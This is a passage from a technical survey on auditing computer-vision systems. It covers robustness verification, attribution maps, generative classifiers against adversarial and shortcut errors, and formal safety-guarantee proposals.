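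Object detectors can also miss objects entirely, and adding a safety margin to each box does not help a pedestrian who has no box. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a guarantee covers missed objects only if the method calibrates the confidence threshold above which the detector reports an object, or enlarges the existing boxes until they cover the missed objects. Enlarging boxes fails on any image without a detection. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds that a change in weather, lighting or sensors may violate exchangeability, which is a problem for cars because they have to drive in the rain.

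### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification can prove something about a single image, without statistics. Let f_k(x) be the network's score for label k on image x. The label c is robust if

f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other label k and every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every i

where i runs over the image's colour values and ε is the largest change allowed to each.

No one can test every such image, so a verifier calculates ranges instead. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Continuing layer by layer gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for "mug" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the verifier has proved that the network labels every such image "mug". If the ranges overlap, they may be too loose, so the verifier splits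 the problem into cases and recalculates the ranges for each.

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Many of the problems did not involve images, but it proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved just 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, even though ε was only 1/255 of the colour range. For a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO, it proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still identify the object correctly.

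A network that labels every image "mug" would be perfectly robust, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the label is both correct and provably robust. The table shows three networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible.

| Images | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
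| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so provable robustness still requires giving up a lot of accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images in the first row, so the true share of labels that are both robust and correct could be as high as 72.6%. The competition also included 45 robustness questions about three traffic-sign networks, one of which is the network that classifies German signs so well. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

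The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, gave none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but the organisers could fault a claimed proof only if another tool found a counterexample. ACT, another of the tools, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, far more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

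Stability is also a narrow property. A wrong label can be stable, and changing each colour value by 2/255 is barely visible, whereas moving the camera a few centimetres changes many pixels by much more. A proof about camera movement requires a model of image formation to work out which images the movement would produce. One benchmark uses a dense 3D scan of a room to do this. It covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted six. Another benchmark connects a network that generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance to one that estimates the distance. A proof about the combined network covers only pictures that the generator can make, so an auditor still has to check what the generator leaves out.

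### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. These maps are among the most popular ways to explain a single prediction, and they can reveal faults. For example, if the map for "mug" highlights the coaster, the network may have learned to recognise coasters.

It is hard to tell whether a saliency map is accurate, because people can mark where the mug is but not which pixels the network relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that a map can therefore misrepresent what the network relied on even if it covers the object neatly, and can be accurate even if it highlights the background.

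One way to test a map is to delete pixels, starting with those it ranks as most important, and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports this test on 200 images, using Grad-CAM maps. The area under the confidence curve was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random deletion (lower is better). The maps also depended on what the network had learned, as they should. However, each map cell covered 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps could pick out the hand but not separate the fingers.

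*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises studies in which some attribution methods produced maps that hardly depended on the network's parameters, and several ranked pixels little better than chance. Invisible changes to the image also altered the maps. Even the deletion test's results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers don't report, such as the baseline image that a method compares with the input.

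An auditor would most want an explanation when the network has made a mistake. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports that every method it tested scored lower when the task was to find evidence for the correct label that the network had missed. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) recommends testing on synthetic images with known answers, which can at least identify the worst methods. But even a perfect map shows only which pixels mattered, not what they should look like, so there is no predicted image to subtract from the photograph.

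### Error models for whole systems

For an automatic braking system, the detector's mistakes matter only if they cause the car to hit something. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the detector with a statistical model of its errors:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Measure how often the detector finds the obstacle in each bin, and calculate a confidence interval for that rate.
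3. Widen the interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin.
4. Combine these intervals with a model of the car's motion and brakes, and use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the lowest and highest possible chance of stopping safely.

If the confidence interval in a bin runs from p_low to p_high, the third step changes it to

[p_low − δ, p_high + δ]

where δ is the amount by which a fitted curve of detection rate against distance varies across the bin.

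The test used the detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. 500 runs at constant speed produced 181,000 detection results, which were used to build the model. The braking system then controlled the car in another 500 runs, of which 330 ended in a crash. That puts the true chance of a safe stop between 30% and 38%, and the full method's intervals contained this range for every bin width tried. An earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never gave a result that contained the true value.

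The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate changes within each bin, which the experiment supports but doesn't establish. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 results as independent. Successive frames from one approach to a car are nearly identical, so the results may contain far less information than 181,000 independent ones would, as with the pixels that came in identical blocks of four.

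Such a model describes the detector only in the conditions where someone measured it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that uses new data to estimate the probability that the old intervals still hold. In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests under the original conditions, and 0.0000 in ten tests with a biased sensor. But the biases were large, because the researchers left out smaller ones that they could not clearly classify. Each reported probability is also a median over the robot's possible positions, so the model could be badly wrong in almost half of them without lowering the median.

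### What the output predicts

Suppose an auditor has a single photograph that a network has labelled "mug". Accuracy, calibration, conformal coverage and robustness proofs do not compare that label with the photograph. The first three describe the network's average performance over many images. A robustness proof does concern this photograph, but it shows only that nearby images get the same label.

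To do that, one would need the probability of the photograph given the label, which is an average over every scene that contains a mug:

P(I | mug) = ∫ P(I | S) × P(S | mug) dS

An ordinary classifier supplies neither factor in the integral, which is why its bare label predicts no particular image.

Other outputs predict more. A box predicts roughly where the object's edges are, and an outline predicts its whole silhouette. Shi and colleagues used the silhouette as one of their checks. A depth map predicts what a second camera would see from a known position. A shape and a pose predict the depth at every visible point on the object, and with surface colour and lighting added, they also predict its pixels. An auditor can check any of these predictions regardless of what produced the output, as 3DP3 did when it rendered and scored DenseFusion's poses.

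A perception system can therefore be audited by rendering if its output implies a prediction about the data, even if the system is a trained network. A discriminative network that returns a shape and a pose can be checked this way, as 3DP3 can. The auditor does have to supply the renderer and the noise level, and the result of the check depends on how accurate they are.

The same test also limits what rendering can check in an inverse graphics system. In 3DP3, "mug" is the name of one particular shape in the system's library. A good fit supports the claim that something of that shape is there, but it can't show whether the object is for drinking or is a sugar bowl with a handle.

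### When a label is enough

Many tasks need only the label, and for those, rendering a scene may be wasted effort. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car at a junction, which has to know whether the light is red or green, not the exact shape of the lamp housing. The paper considers it intractable to specify the probability of every possible camera image, so it feeds a classifier's probabilities into the planning system instead.

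Bayes' rule shows why this can work. For two states s and s′, such as green and red,

P(I | s) / P(I | s′) = [P(s | I) / P(s′ | I)] × [P(s′) / P(s)]

The strength of an image's evidence for a state is the classifier's odds for that state divided by the state's odds in the training data. If half of the training images showed a green light and the classifier gives green a probability of 90%, the image favours green by nine to one. A car that had given green a 20% probability before seeing the image should now raise it to 69%. A classifier with correct probabilities therefore provides the same evidence as a full model of the image, without a renderer.

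The classifier's probabilities have to be correct for the image being classified, and calibration on clean images doesn't ensure that. Schäfers and colleagues therefore discarded or gave less weight to predictions that the classifier marked as uncertain, which made their system more robust to damaged images.

Categories such as "pedestrian" are harder to handle by rendering because they have no agreed definition that a programmer could turn into a scene generator. Someone would have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter, a child in a pushchair or a worker halfway out of a manhole, and whether it excludes a shop mannequin. People settle such questions by labelling examples, and a classifier learns from those labels. A hand-written model would replace thousands of inconsistent human judgements with one programmer's opinion, which would be easier to read but not necessarily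 better.

This is a good argument against requiring a generative definition of every category, but a weaker one against rendering. The car also has to detect that something solid and about 1.5 metres tall is twelve metres ahead. We can predict sensor data from that description, whatever we call the object. A network could output both the category and the geometry, and an auditor could check the first statistically and the second by rendering.

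The table applies the four audit questions to both kinds of system.

| Question | Inverse graphics system | Trained classifier or detector |
|---|---|---|
| What was assumed? | Prior, renderer and noise rule are in the code, unless a network supplies them | Training images and labels are open to inspection, but what the network learned from them mostly isn't |
| Was the search adequate? | Repeated runs and simulated scenes reveal many faults, but guarantees are rare | A plain classifier doesn't search; a verifier can look for small changes that alter its answer |
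| Does the answer fit? | Residuals test it on each image | No test for a bare label; the same residuals for a shape and pose |
| Could another answer fit as well? | The posterior or a second search can show alternatives, but only within the model | Calibrated probabilities and conformal sets list alternatives, with reliability that holds on average for similar images |

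## Whether scoring by synthesis prevents adversarial and shortcut errors

A generative classifier returns only a label, not a scene hypothesis, but it chooses the label by scoring how well a separate generative model of each class explains the image. If the model for "mug" explains a photograph better than the model for "bowl", the answer is "mug". Some researchers hoped that this would prevent adversarial and shortcut errors, which are common in discriminative models.

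A network makes a shortcut error when it relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany the object. If most of the mugs in the training photographs stand on coasters, a network can do well by recognising coasters, and will then fail on a mug without one. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network mislabels it. Both errors are hard to avoid because training a discriminative model rewards any cue that separates the classes, however small or irrelevant. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image. The coaster fills only some of the pixels, and the "bowl" model still has to account for the mug's handle.

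For a simple generative classifier, part of this argument is a theorem. Suppose each class c has a network G_c that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and that its score depends on the distance from the photograph x to the closest image that the network can produce:

d_c(x) = min over z of |G_c(z) − x|

Here distance means the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Altering the photograph by a distance ε can change each d_c by at most ε. If the closest "7" is 3 units away and the closest "1" is 5 units away, an attacker has to alter the image by at least 1 unit to make them equal. In general, the label is safe against any change smaller than

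ε = (d_wrong − d_right) / 2

This is true whether the networks are good or bad. But it is useful only if the gap is large and the right class is closer. That requires each network to produce nearly all images of its own class and few that resemble another class. If the "1" network can also produce sevens, the gap disappears.

### Ten networks for ten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind and named it ABS, for analysis by synthesis. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. ABS uses variational autoencoders, which pair an encoder that compresses an image into a list of numbers with a decoder that turns such a list back into an image. It works like this:

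1. Train ten autoencoders, each on the images of one digit.
2. For a new image, leave out the encoders, because small changes to the image could fool them like any other network. Instead, give each decoder 8,000 random lists of numbers and keep the best.
3. Improve that list with 50 steps of gradient descent.
4. Score each digit y by ℓ_y = max over z of [ −|G_y(z) − x|² / (2σ²) − K(z) ], plus a constant. K(z) is a penalty for unusual lists. The score is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image given the digit.
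5. Compare the ten bounds by converting them to probabilities:

p(y | x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

The scale α sets how strongly a difference in score affects the probabilities. The constant η is for images that aren't digits. It makes every probability approach 10% when all ten digits fit badly. Without it, the classifier could be nearly certain of whichever digit fits least badly, like the mug program when shown a teapot.

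Schott and colleagues ran many kinds of attack on ABS and several other networks, and counted a network as failing on an image if any attack worked. They also tested Binary ABS, a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table shows how often each network was still right when an attacker could change the image by up to a given amount. Pixel values run from zero to one, so a total distance of 1.5 is slightly more than the distance needed to turn two black pixels white.

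| Allowed change | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with rounding | Adversarially trained network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Total distance of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.3 at every pixel | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network had learned from normal images and from images altered as in the third row. It did best on that row and misclassified every image in the fourth. ABS had no such training and resisted two of the three kinds of change, but it failed almost completely against the other. The theorem may explain this failure, since a change of 0.3 at each of 784 pixels adds up to a distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, more than five times the limit in the second row. Binary ABS did much better against this kind of change, but much of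 the improvement came from the rounding, which also raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%.

The results also depend on the limits set on attack size. When attacks could change every pixel, the median size of the smallest successful attack was 0.44 for Binary ABS and 0.34 for the adversarially trained network, so a limit of 0.35 instead of 0.3 would have reversed their ranking.

The score is simple enough that Schott and colleagues could also calculate a guaranteed safe distance for each image without tracing ranges of values through a network's layers, as verifiers do. This distance averaged 0.69 for ABS, against 0.48 for an earlier method. Even the ABS figure is less than it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white, and much less than the 2.3 that the best attacks typically needed. The calculation also assumes that the search found the closest image each decoder can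 produce. Schott and colleagues think it usually came very near, but if it missed a closer image, the true safe distance could be smaller.

The smallest successful attacks on the ordinary network were almost invisible, while those on ABS often produced something between two digits, which a person might also misread. Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it to raise each model's confidence in a digit. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks assigned high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

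They acknowledge that the search inside ABS makes it hard to attack, since many attacks rely on calculating how each pixel affects the answer. ABS may therefore look more robust than it is. They designed an attack specifically for ABS and released the model so that others could try to attack it.

### From digits to photographs

In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 photographs, ABS classified only 54% correctly, compared with over 95% for ordinary networks. Schott and colleagues suggested that better generative models and training might close the gap.

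Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, replaced the ten networks with one generator that takes the class as an input. For each class, their program runs a 200-step search from each of ten random starting points, so a ten-class problem takes 20,000 steps per image. The program correctly classified 97.5% of unaltered digits and 95.8% of a sample altered by attackers who could see only its answers. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 84.5% to between 72% and 78% under a simpler attack of the same kind. They did not test photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so the paper gives no evidence that the method works beyond simple images on plain backgrounds.

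Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, examined whether better generators would help, and found both a theoretical and a practical obstacle. The theoretical obstacle is a counterexample in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all examples of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. Class B lies mostly further out, with an even smaller share inside the ball. A model that spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell matches the true distribution of class A almost exactly, because nearly all of that volume is in the shell. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, making a ball's radius 1% larger multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. But the model puts far too little of class A inside the ball, so it assigns every point there to class B.

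An attacker can therefore take almost any example of class A, move it slightly inwards and get a confident wrong answer. The likelihood rises as the point moves, so a detector for improbable inputs won't flag it. A generative classifier can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution, by the usual measure, and still be easy to fool. This rules out a general guarantee of robustness, though it doesn't prove that real photographs are arranged this way.

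Classifying by likelihood is difficult in practice because the class hardly affects the likelihood. A good model needs about 10,600 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 photograph. Knowing which of ten classes it belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about 0.03% of the total. A model trained to maximise likelihood can therefore do almost as well without using the class. Fetaya and colleagues trained a version of Glow, the flow network from the earlier experiments on unfamiliar images, and it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a reward for correct classification raised its accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

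A wrong label doesn't look like a bad fit either. A log-likelihood difference of only about 12 nats makes a classifier 99.999% sure of one class over another, and log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one photograph to the next.

Fetaya and colleagues demonstrated the problem by gradually blending one image into another of a different class. A classifier that had learned the classes well should flag the blends in the middle as improbable. On MNIST, the classifier failed to do so for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none of the blends between 1,179 pairs, and on average it gave them slightly higher likelihoods than the real photographs. One attack designed to both mislead the classifier and avoid being flagged failed on every digit and succeeded on every photograph.

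They then placed MNIST digits on grey photographic backgrounds. The classifier still read 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of two images again scored as well as real ones. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the backgrounds must have caused the failure. This is a problem for the original argument that having to account for the whole image protects the classifier. When most of the image has nothing to do with the class, the model mostly fits the background.

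### A second look at the defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks that are too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of 13 published defences and defeated them all to some degree. One was a generative classifier by Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma, which also used a variational autoencoder. It had seemed hard to fool in its original evaluation, but the new attacks reduced its accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

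How well this "generative" classifier could reconstruct an image had little influence on its answer. Its score was the sum of four terms, including reconstruction quality. The only term that differed much between classes came from a part of the network that predicts the label. The classifier also drew random numbers each time it ran, and misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time.

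Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ABS, and left open whether their methods would work on it. Their paper therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ABS figures for MNIST, though the history of such defences is a reason for caution.

### Images chosen to split the models

Adversarial tests need a correct label for the altered image, which becomes doubtful once the changes are large. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this by creating images on which two models disagree and then asking people what they saw. At least one of the models must differ from the human answer. Starting from noise, their program adjusts an image x to increase

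min { p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }

This is high only if model A finds a 7 and no 3, while model B finds a 3 and no 7.

One study compared nine models of MNIST, including ABS, in all 36 pairs. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of the resulting images and 100 images of ordinary digits. When both models in a pair were discriminative, the images usually looked like nothing in particular to people, even though both models were confident. When one was ABS or another model that works by reconstruction or likelihood, people almost always recognised the digit that model had chosen.

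ABS predicted the human ratings best. This doesn't seem to be because it has a separate network for each digit, since giving a discriminative model ten separate networks didn't make it more like people. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to model their distribution. No model fully explained the human answers. The experiment is good evidence that ABS relies on more human-like features of digits, but not that it can resist a determined attacker.

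### Shortcuts

The evidence on shortcuts is newer and more favourable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To classify one, the program adds random noise, has the model predict that noise on the assumption of each class in turn, and chooses the class with the smallest average error:

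error(y) = average over noise n and noise level t of |n̂(x_t, y) − n|²

where x_t is the noisy image and n̂ is the predicted noise.

They tested four image datasets and one text dataset. Waterbirds has images of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds, and the hard cases are those with the wrong background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals, plus slides from a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years, and CivilComments has online comments that may be toxic. The table compares the generative classifiers with standard discriminative training and with the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

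| Data | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Hard test: standard | Hard test: best counter-method | Hard test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

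The generative classifiers scored highest on all five hard tests without being given any information about the shortcut. But their lead on CelebA was only half a point, and their ordinary accuracy on CivilComments was almost 11 points lower. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which makes the comparison fair, but many users would start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection, and that could change the size of the gap.

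The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative model had 26 million, but enlarging the discriminative models didn't help. On the text data, Li and colleagues compared a generative and a discriminative model with the same architecture and size. The generative model scored 61.4% on the hard test, and the discriminative model scored 35.7%. Training the discriminative model to also predict the text, without reference to the label, left its score almost unchanged at 35.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from modelling the input given the label.

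Their explanation is that once a discriminative model can label most training examples using the shortcut, its errors on them are close to zero and it has little left to learn from them. A generative model can always improve its description of an example, so it keeps learning from all of them, including about the features that define the class.

A generative classifier still learns the shortcut along with the true feature, the background as well as the bird, and gives more weight to whichever follows the label more consistently. Li and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the true feature varied little within each class, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands. When they made the true feature four times as variable, the generative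 method did worse on both the ordinary and the hard cases. By the same logic, if every mug stood on an identical coaster and the mugs themselves varied widely, a generative classifier might well depend on the coaster.

### The cost, and a faster alternative

Li and colleagues call the amount of computation such classifiers need "impractically high". The program must run the network many times for each class, so 1,000 classes take about 100 times as much computation as ten.

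Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used an autoregressive model instead. It converts an image into a series of maps, from coarse to fine, made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If r_k is the k-th map, the likelihood is

P(x | y) = Π_k P(r_k | r₁, …, r_{k−1}, y)

which takes one pass through the network per class. The coarse maps are small and usually enough to eliminate most classes, so only a few candidates need the full calculation. The table shows results on 100 classes from ImageNet, and on sketches of similar objects.

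| Classifier | Photographs | Sketches | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 45.5% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 52.0% | 16.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 4,649 |

The autoregressive classifier needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,000 times more than ResNet-50, which is more accurate. The autoregressive classifier also lacks the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches. On the other four sets of unusual images, it beat ResNet-50 only on a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where both did badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model's robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise, not from being generative. If so, having to explain the whole image can't be the main reason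 for that robustness.

They found another weakness directly relevant to adversarial examples. Adding slight noise to an image's internal representation produced a picture that looked the same, but 69% of its tokens changed, which changed the likelihood too. The theorem about small changes applies to scores based on pixel distance, not to this likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over several slightly noisy versions raised the basic classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%, so the instability had been causing errors even without an attacker.

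Researchers have used randomised smoothing to restore a guarantee for diffusion classifiers. The program classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no alteration below a calculated size could change the result, except with a small probability that the user sets. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report that such certified defences often take much longer to run or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks. The amount of computation also makes it hard to test diffusion classifiers on all of ImageNet. Stronger attacks have often broken defences that use random numbers or a search when they classify, so RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust networks, excludes such defences, which would also rule out ABS.

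The most successful use of diffusion models against adversarial examples is now to generate millions of extra training images for discriminative networks, which then run at normal speed. Huang and colleagues improved these networks by also training them to match the diffusion model's internal representations. The diffusion model is used only during training, so no synthesis takes place when the classifier labels a photograph.

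### What an auditor can compare

Of these classifiers, ABS offers an auditor the most. Its decoders produce the best 4 and the best 9 they can find for a given image, and anyone can look at both. Leaving aside the penalties K(z), the difference between the two scores is a sum with one term per pixel:

ℓ₄ − ℓ₉ = Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − G₉,ᵢ)² − (xᵢ − G₄,ᵢ)² ] / (2σ²)

A map of these terms shows exactly where the evidence for a 4 rather than a 9 came from, whereas an attribution map for an ordinary network only estimates this. If such a classifier worked for mugs and bowls, the map would show whether it relied on coasters.

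Chen and colleagues make a similar map from their autoregressive model by comparing each token's probability with and without the label. In one example, the map highlights the parts of a bird that favour "little blue heron" over "goose". On tests that add or remove tokens in order of importance, the maps scored slightly better than two general-purpose methods for the final classifier, but worse than one of them for the classifier before fine-tuning. A diffusion classifier averages errors over many noisy copies of the photograph, so it has no single reconstruction to compare with the original.

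Even with ABS, the auditor can't find out what scene the classifier has inferred. The list z has no entry for the direction of a handle or the distance to a table, and a single number may control both the slant and the thickness of a digit. Nobody can check z against physical measurements or use it to predict what a second camera would see. As with the car generator GET3D, the auditor can't tell from the code whether the "mug" decoder also draws bowls.

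*Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) describes RCNet, a classifier that keeps one of these scene variables, the object's pose. It estimates pose and class together by reconstructing the image's neural-network features from a 3D model. Earlier render-and-compare systems classified poorly because each class had its own feature network, which never learned to tell the classes apart. They were also slow because they had to search for a pose under every class. An auditor could check RCNet's pose estimate by rendering it.

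## From checked perception to safety guarantees

A rendered pose that fits the data is evidence about where things are. Before a robot moves its arm, somebody also has to know whether the movement is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a number that answers this, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. In their proposal, three components produce it:

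- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states formally which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. Even in their simplest example, where a car drives a million miles without trouble, the evidence is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would complete the same test about 37% of the time. The result also stops applying if conditions change, such as when other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

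A safety guarantee is only as good as the world model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the proof covers every possible world and so needs no model. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and a causal model that experts have fully audited is at Level 3. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models and cite 3DP3 as an example. They place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for 3DP3, which allows two solid objects to occupy the same space. Level 3 is closer, if experts have fully audited it.

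### What the verifier needs from perception

Suppose the specification requires a robot's gripper never to touch a mug. A verifier might prove that a path is safe if the mug stands at a certain spot with its handle to the left. The proof is useful only if the mug is actually there. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions, which the system has to infer from observations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also lists errors in observations and in the estimated state among the faults that can lead to unsafe decisions.

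Inverse graphics is a natural fit here because its posterior covers the same variables as the specification, such as the position of the mug and the direction of its handle. For an action a and an image I, the risk is

risk(a | I) = ∫ P(harm | S, a) × P(S | I) dS

The mug's handle is hidden somewhere in a 120-degree arc. With the same even prior as before, a path that would hit the handle only if it lay in a particular 10 degrees of that arc has a one-in-twelve risk of collision. A classifier's 97% for "mug" can't be used in this formula because it gives no probability for where the handle is.

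The formula also shows that a system doesn't always need to know the state precisely to act safely. The tip of the handle is 7 cm from the mug's axis, so a path that keeps the gripper 8 cm from the axis is safe whichever way the handle points. The data may therefore fail a non-degeneracy check and still be good enough to guarantee that the action is safe.

Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system that does the second half of this calculation for a robot arm placing objects on a table. A camera can't measure an object's friction or centre of mass, so the system samples several plausible values, simulates the placement with each, and averages the amount of unwanted motion. The system models uncertainty only in these physical properties, and uses a single pose estimate for each object from FoundationPose.

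A batch of 1,024 short simulations took 2.23 seconds. That is enough simulations to compare placements, but far too few to guarantee that one is safe. To be 95% confident that a placement's risk of failure is below one in a million, we would need about three million random simulations without a failure, which would take 1.8 hours at the same rate. The result would also depend on the distributions of friction and mass, which in the full system come from a vision-language model's guesses and its stated confidence in them.

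### Programs that carry proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a stricter standard for the software itself, under which powerful hardware would run only code that carries a formal proof that it meets its specification. An AI could write both the code and the proof, and nobody would have to trust it, because a small program can check the proof with little computation. A valid proof, unlike a good score for a proposed scene, makes further search unnecessary.

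They expect that such code will generally not be a neural network, because networks' inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would instead help discover algorithms and proofs. In vision, a probabilistic program is an obvious candidate for the code that actually runs, which raises the question of what someone could prove about one.

It would be useful to prove that the search uses the right acceptance rule. The proof would rule out the earlier fault, in which the code misstated how often a network proposed left-facing mugs, and would show that the samples follow the posterior in the long run. It would not show that 10,000 steps are enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that hold only as computation increases without limit, but these are of little use to a robot that has two seconds to decide. A theorem about the result of a finite search, like PERCH's limit on unexplained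 points, would be more useful.

Another theorem could establish that the renderer projects points correctly, but proofs about the code cannot show that the prior describes kitchens accurately or that kitchens contain only the objects in the library.

### Criticism and a change of course

Dickson (2024) focuses on this last problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that any model of the physical world is a rough approximation. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He also objects that Dalrymple and colleagues leave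 the problem of initial conditions in a footnote and propose no solution.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also suggest defining a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them, which avoids having to predict what a person will do.

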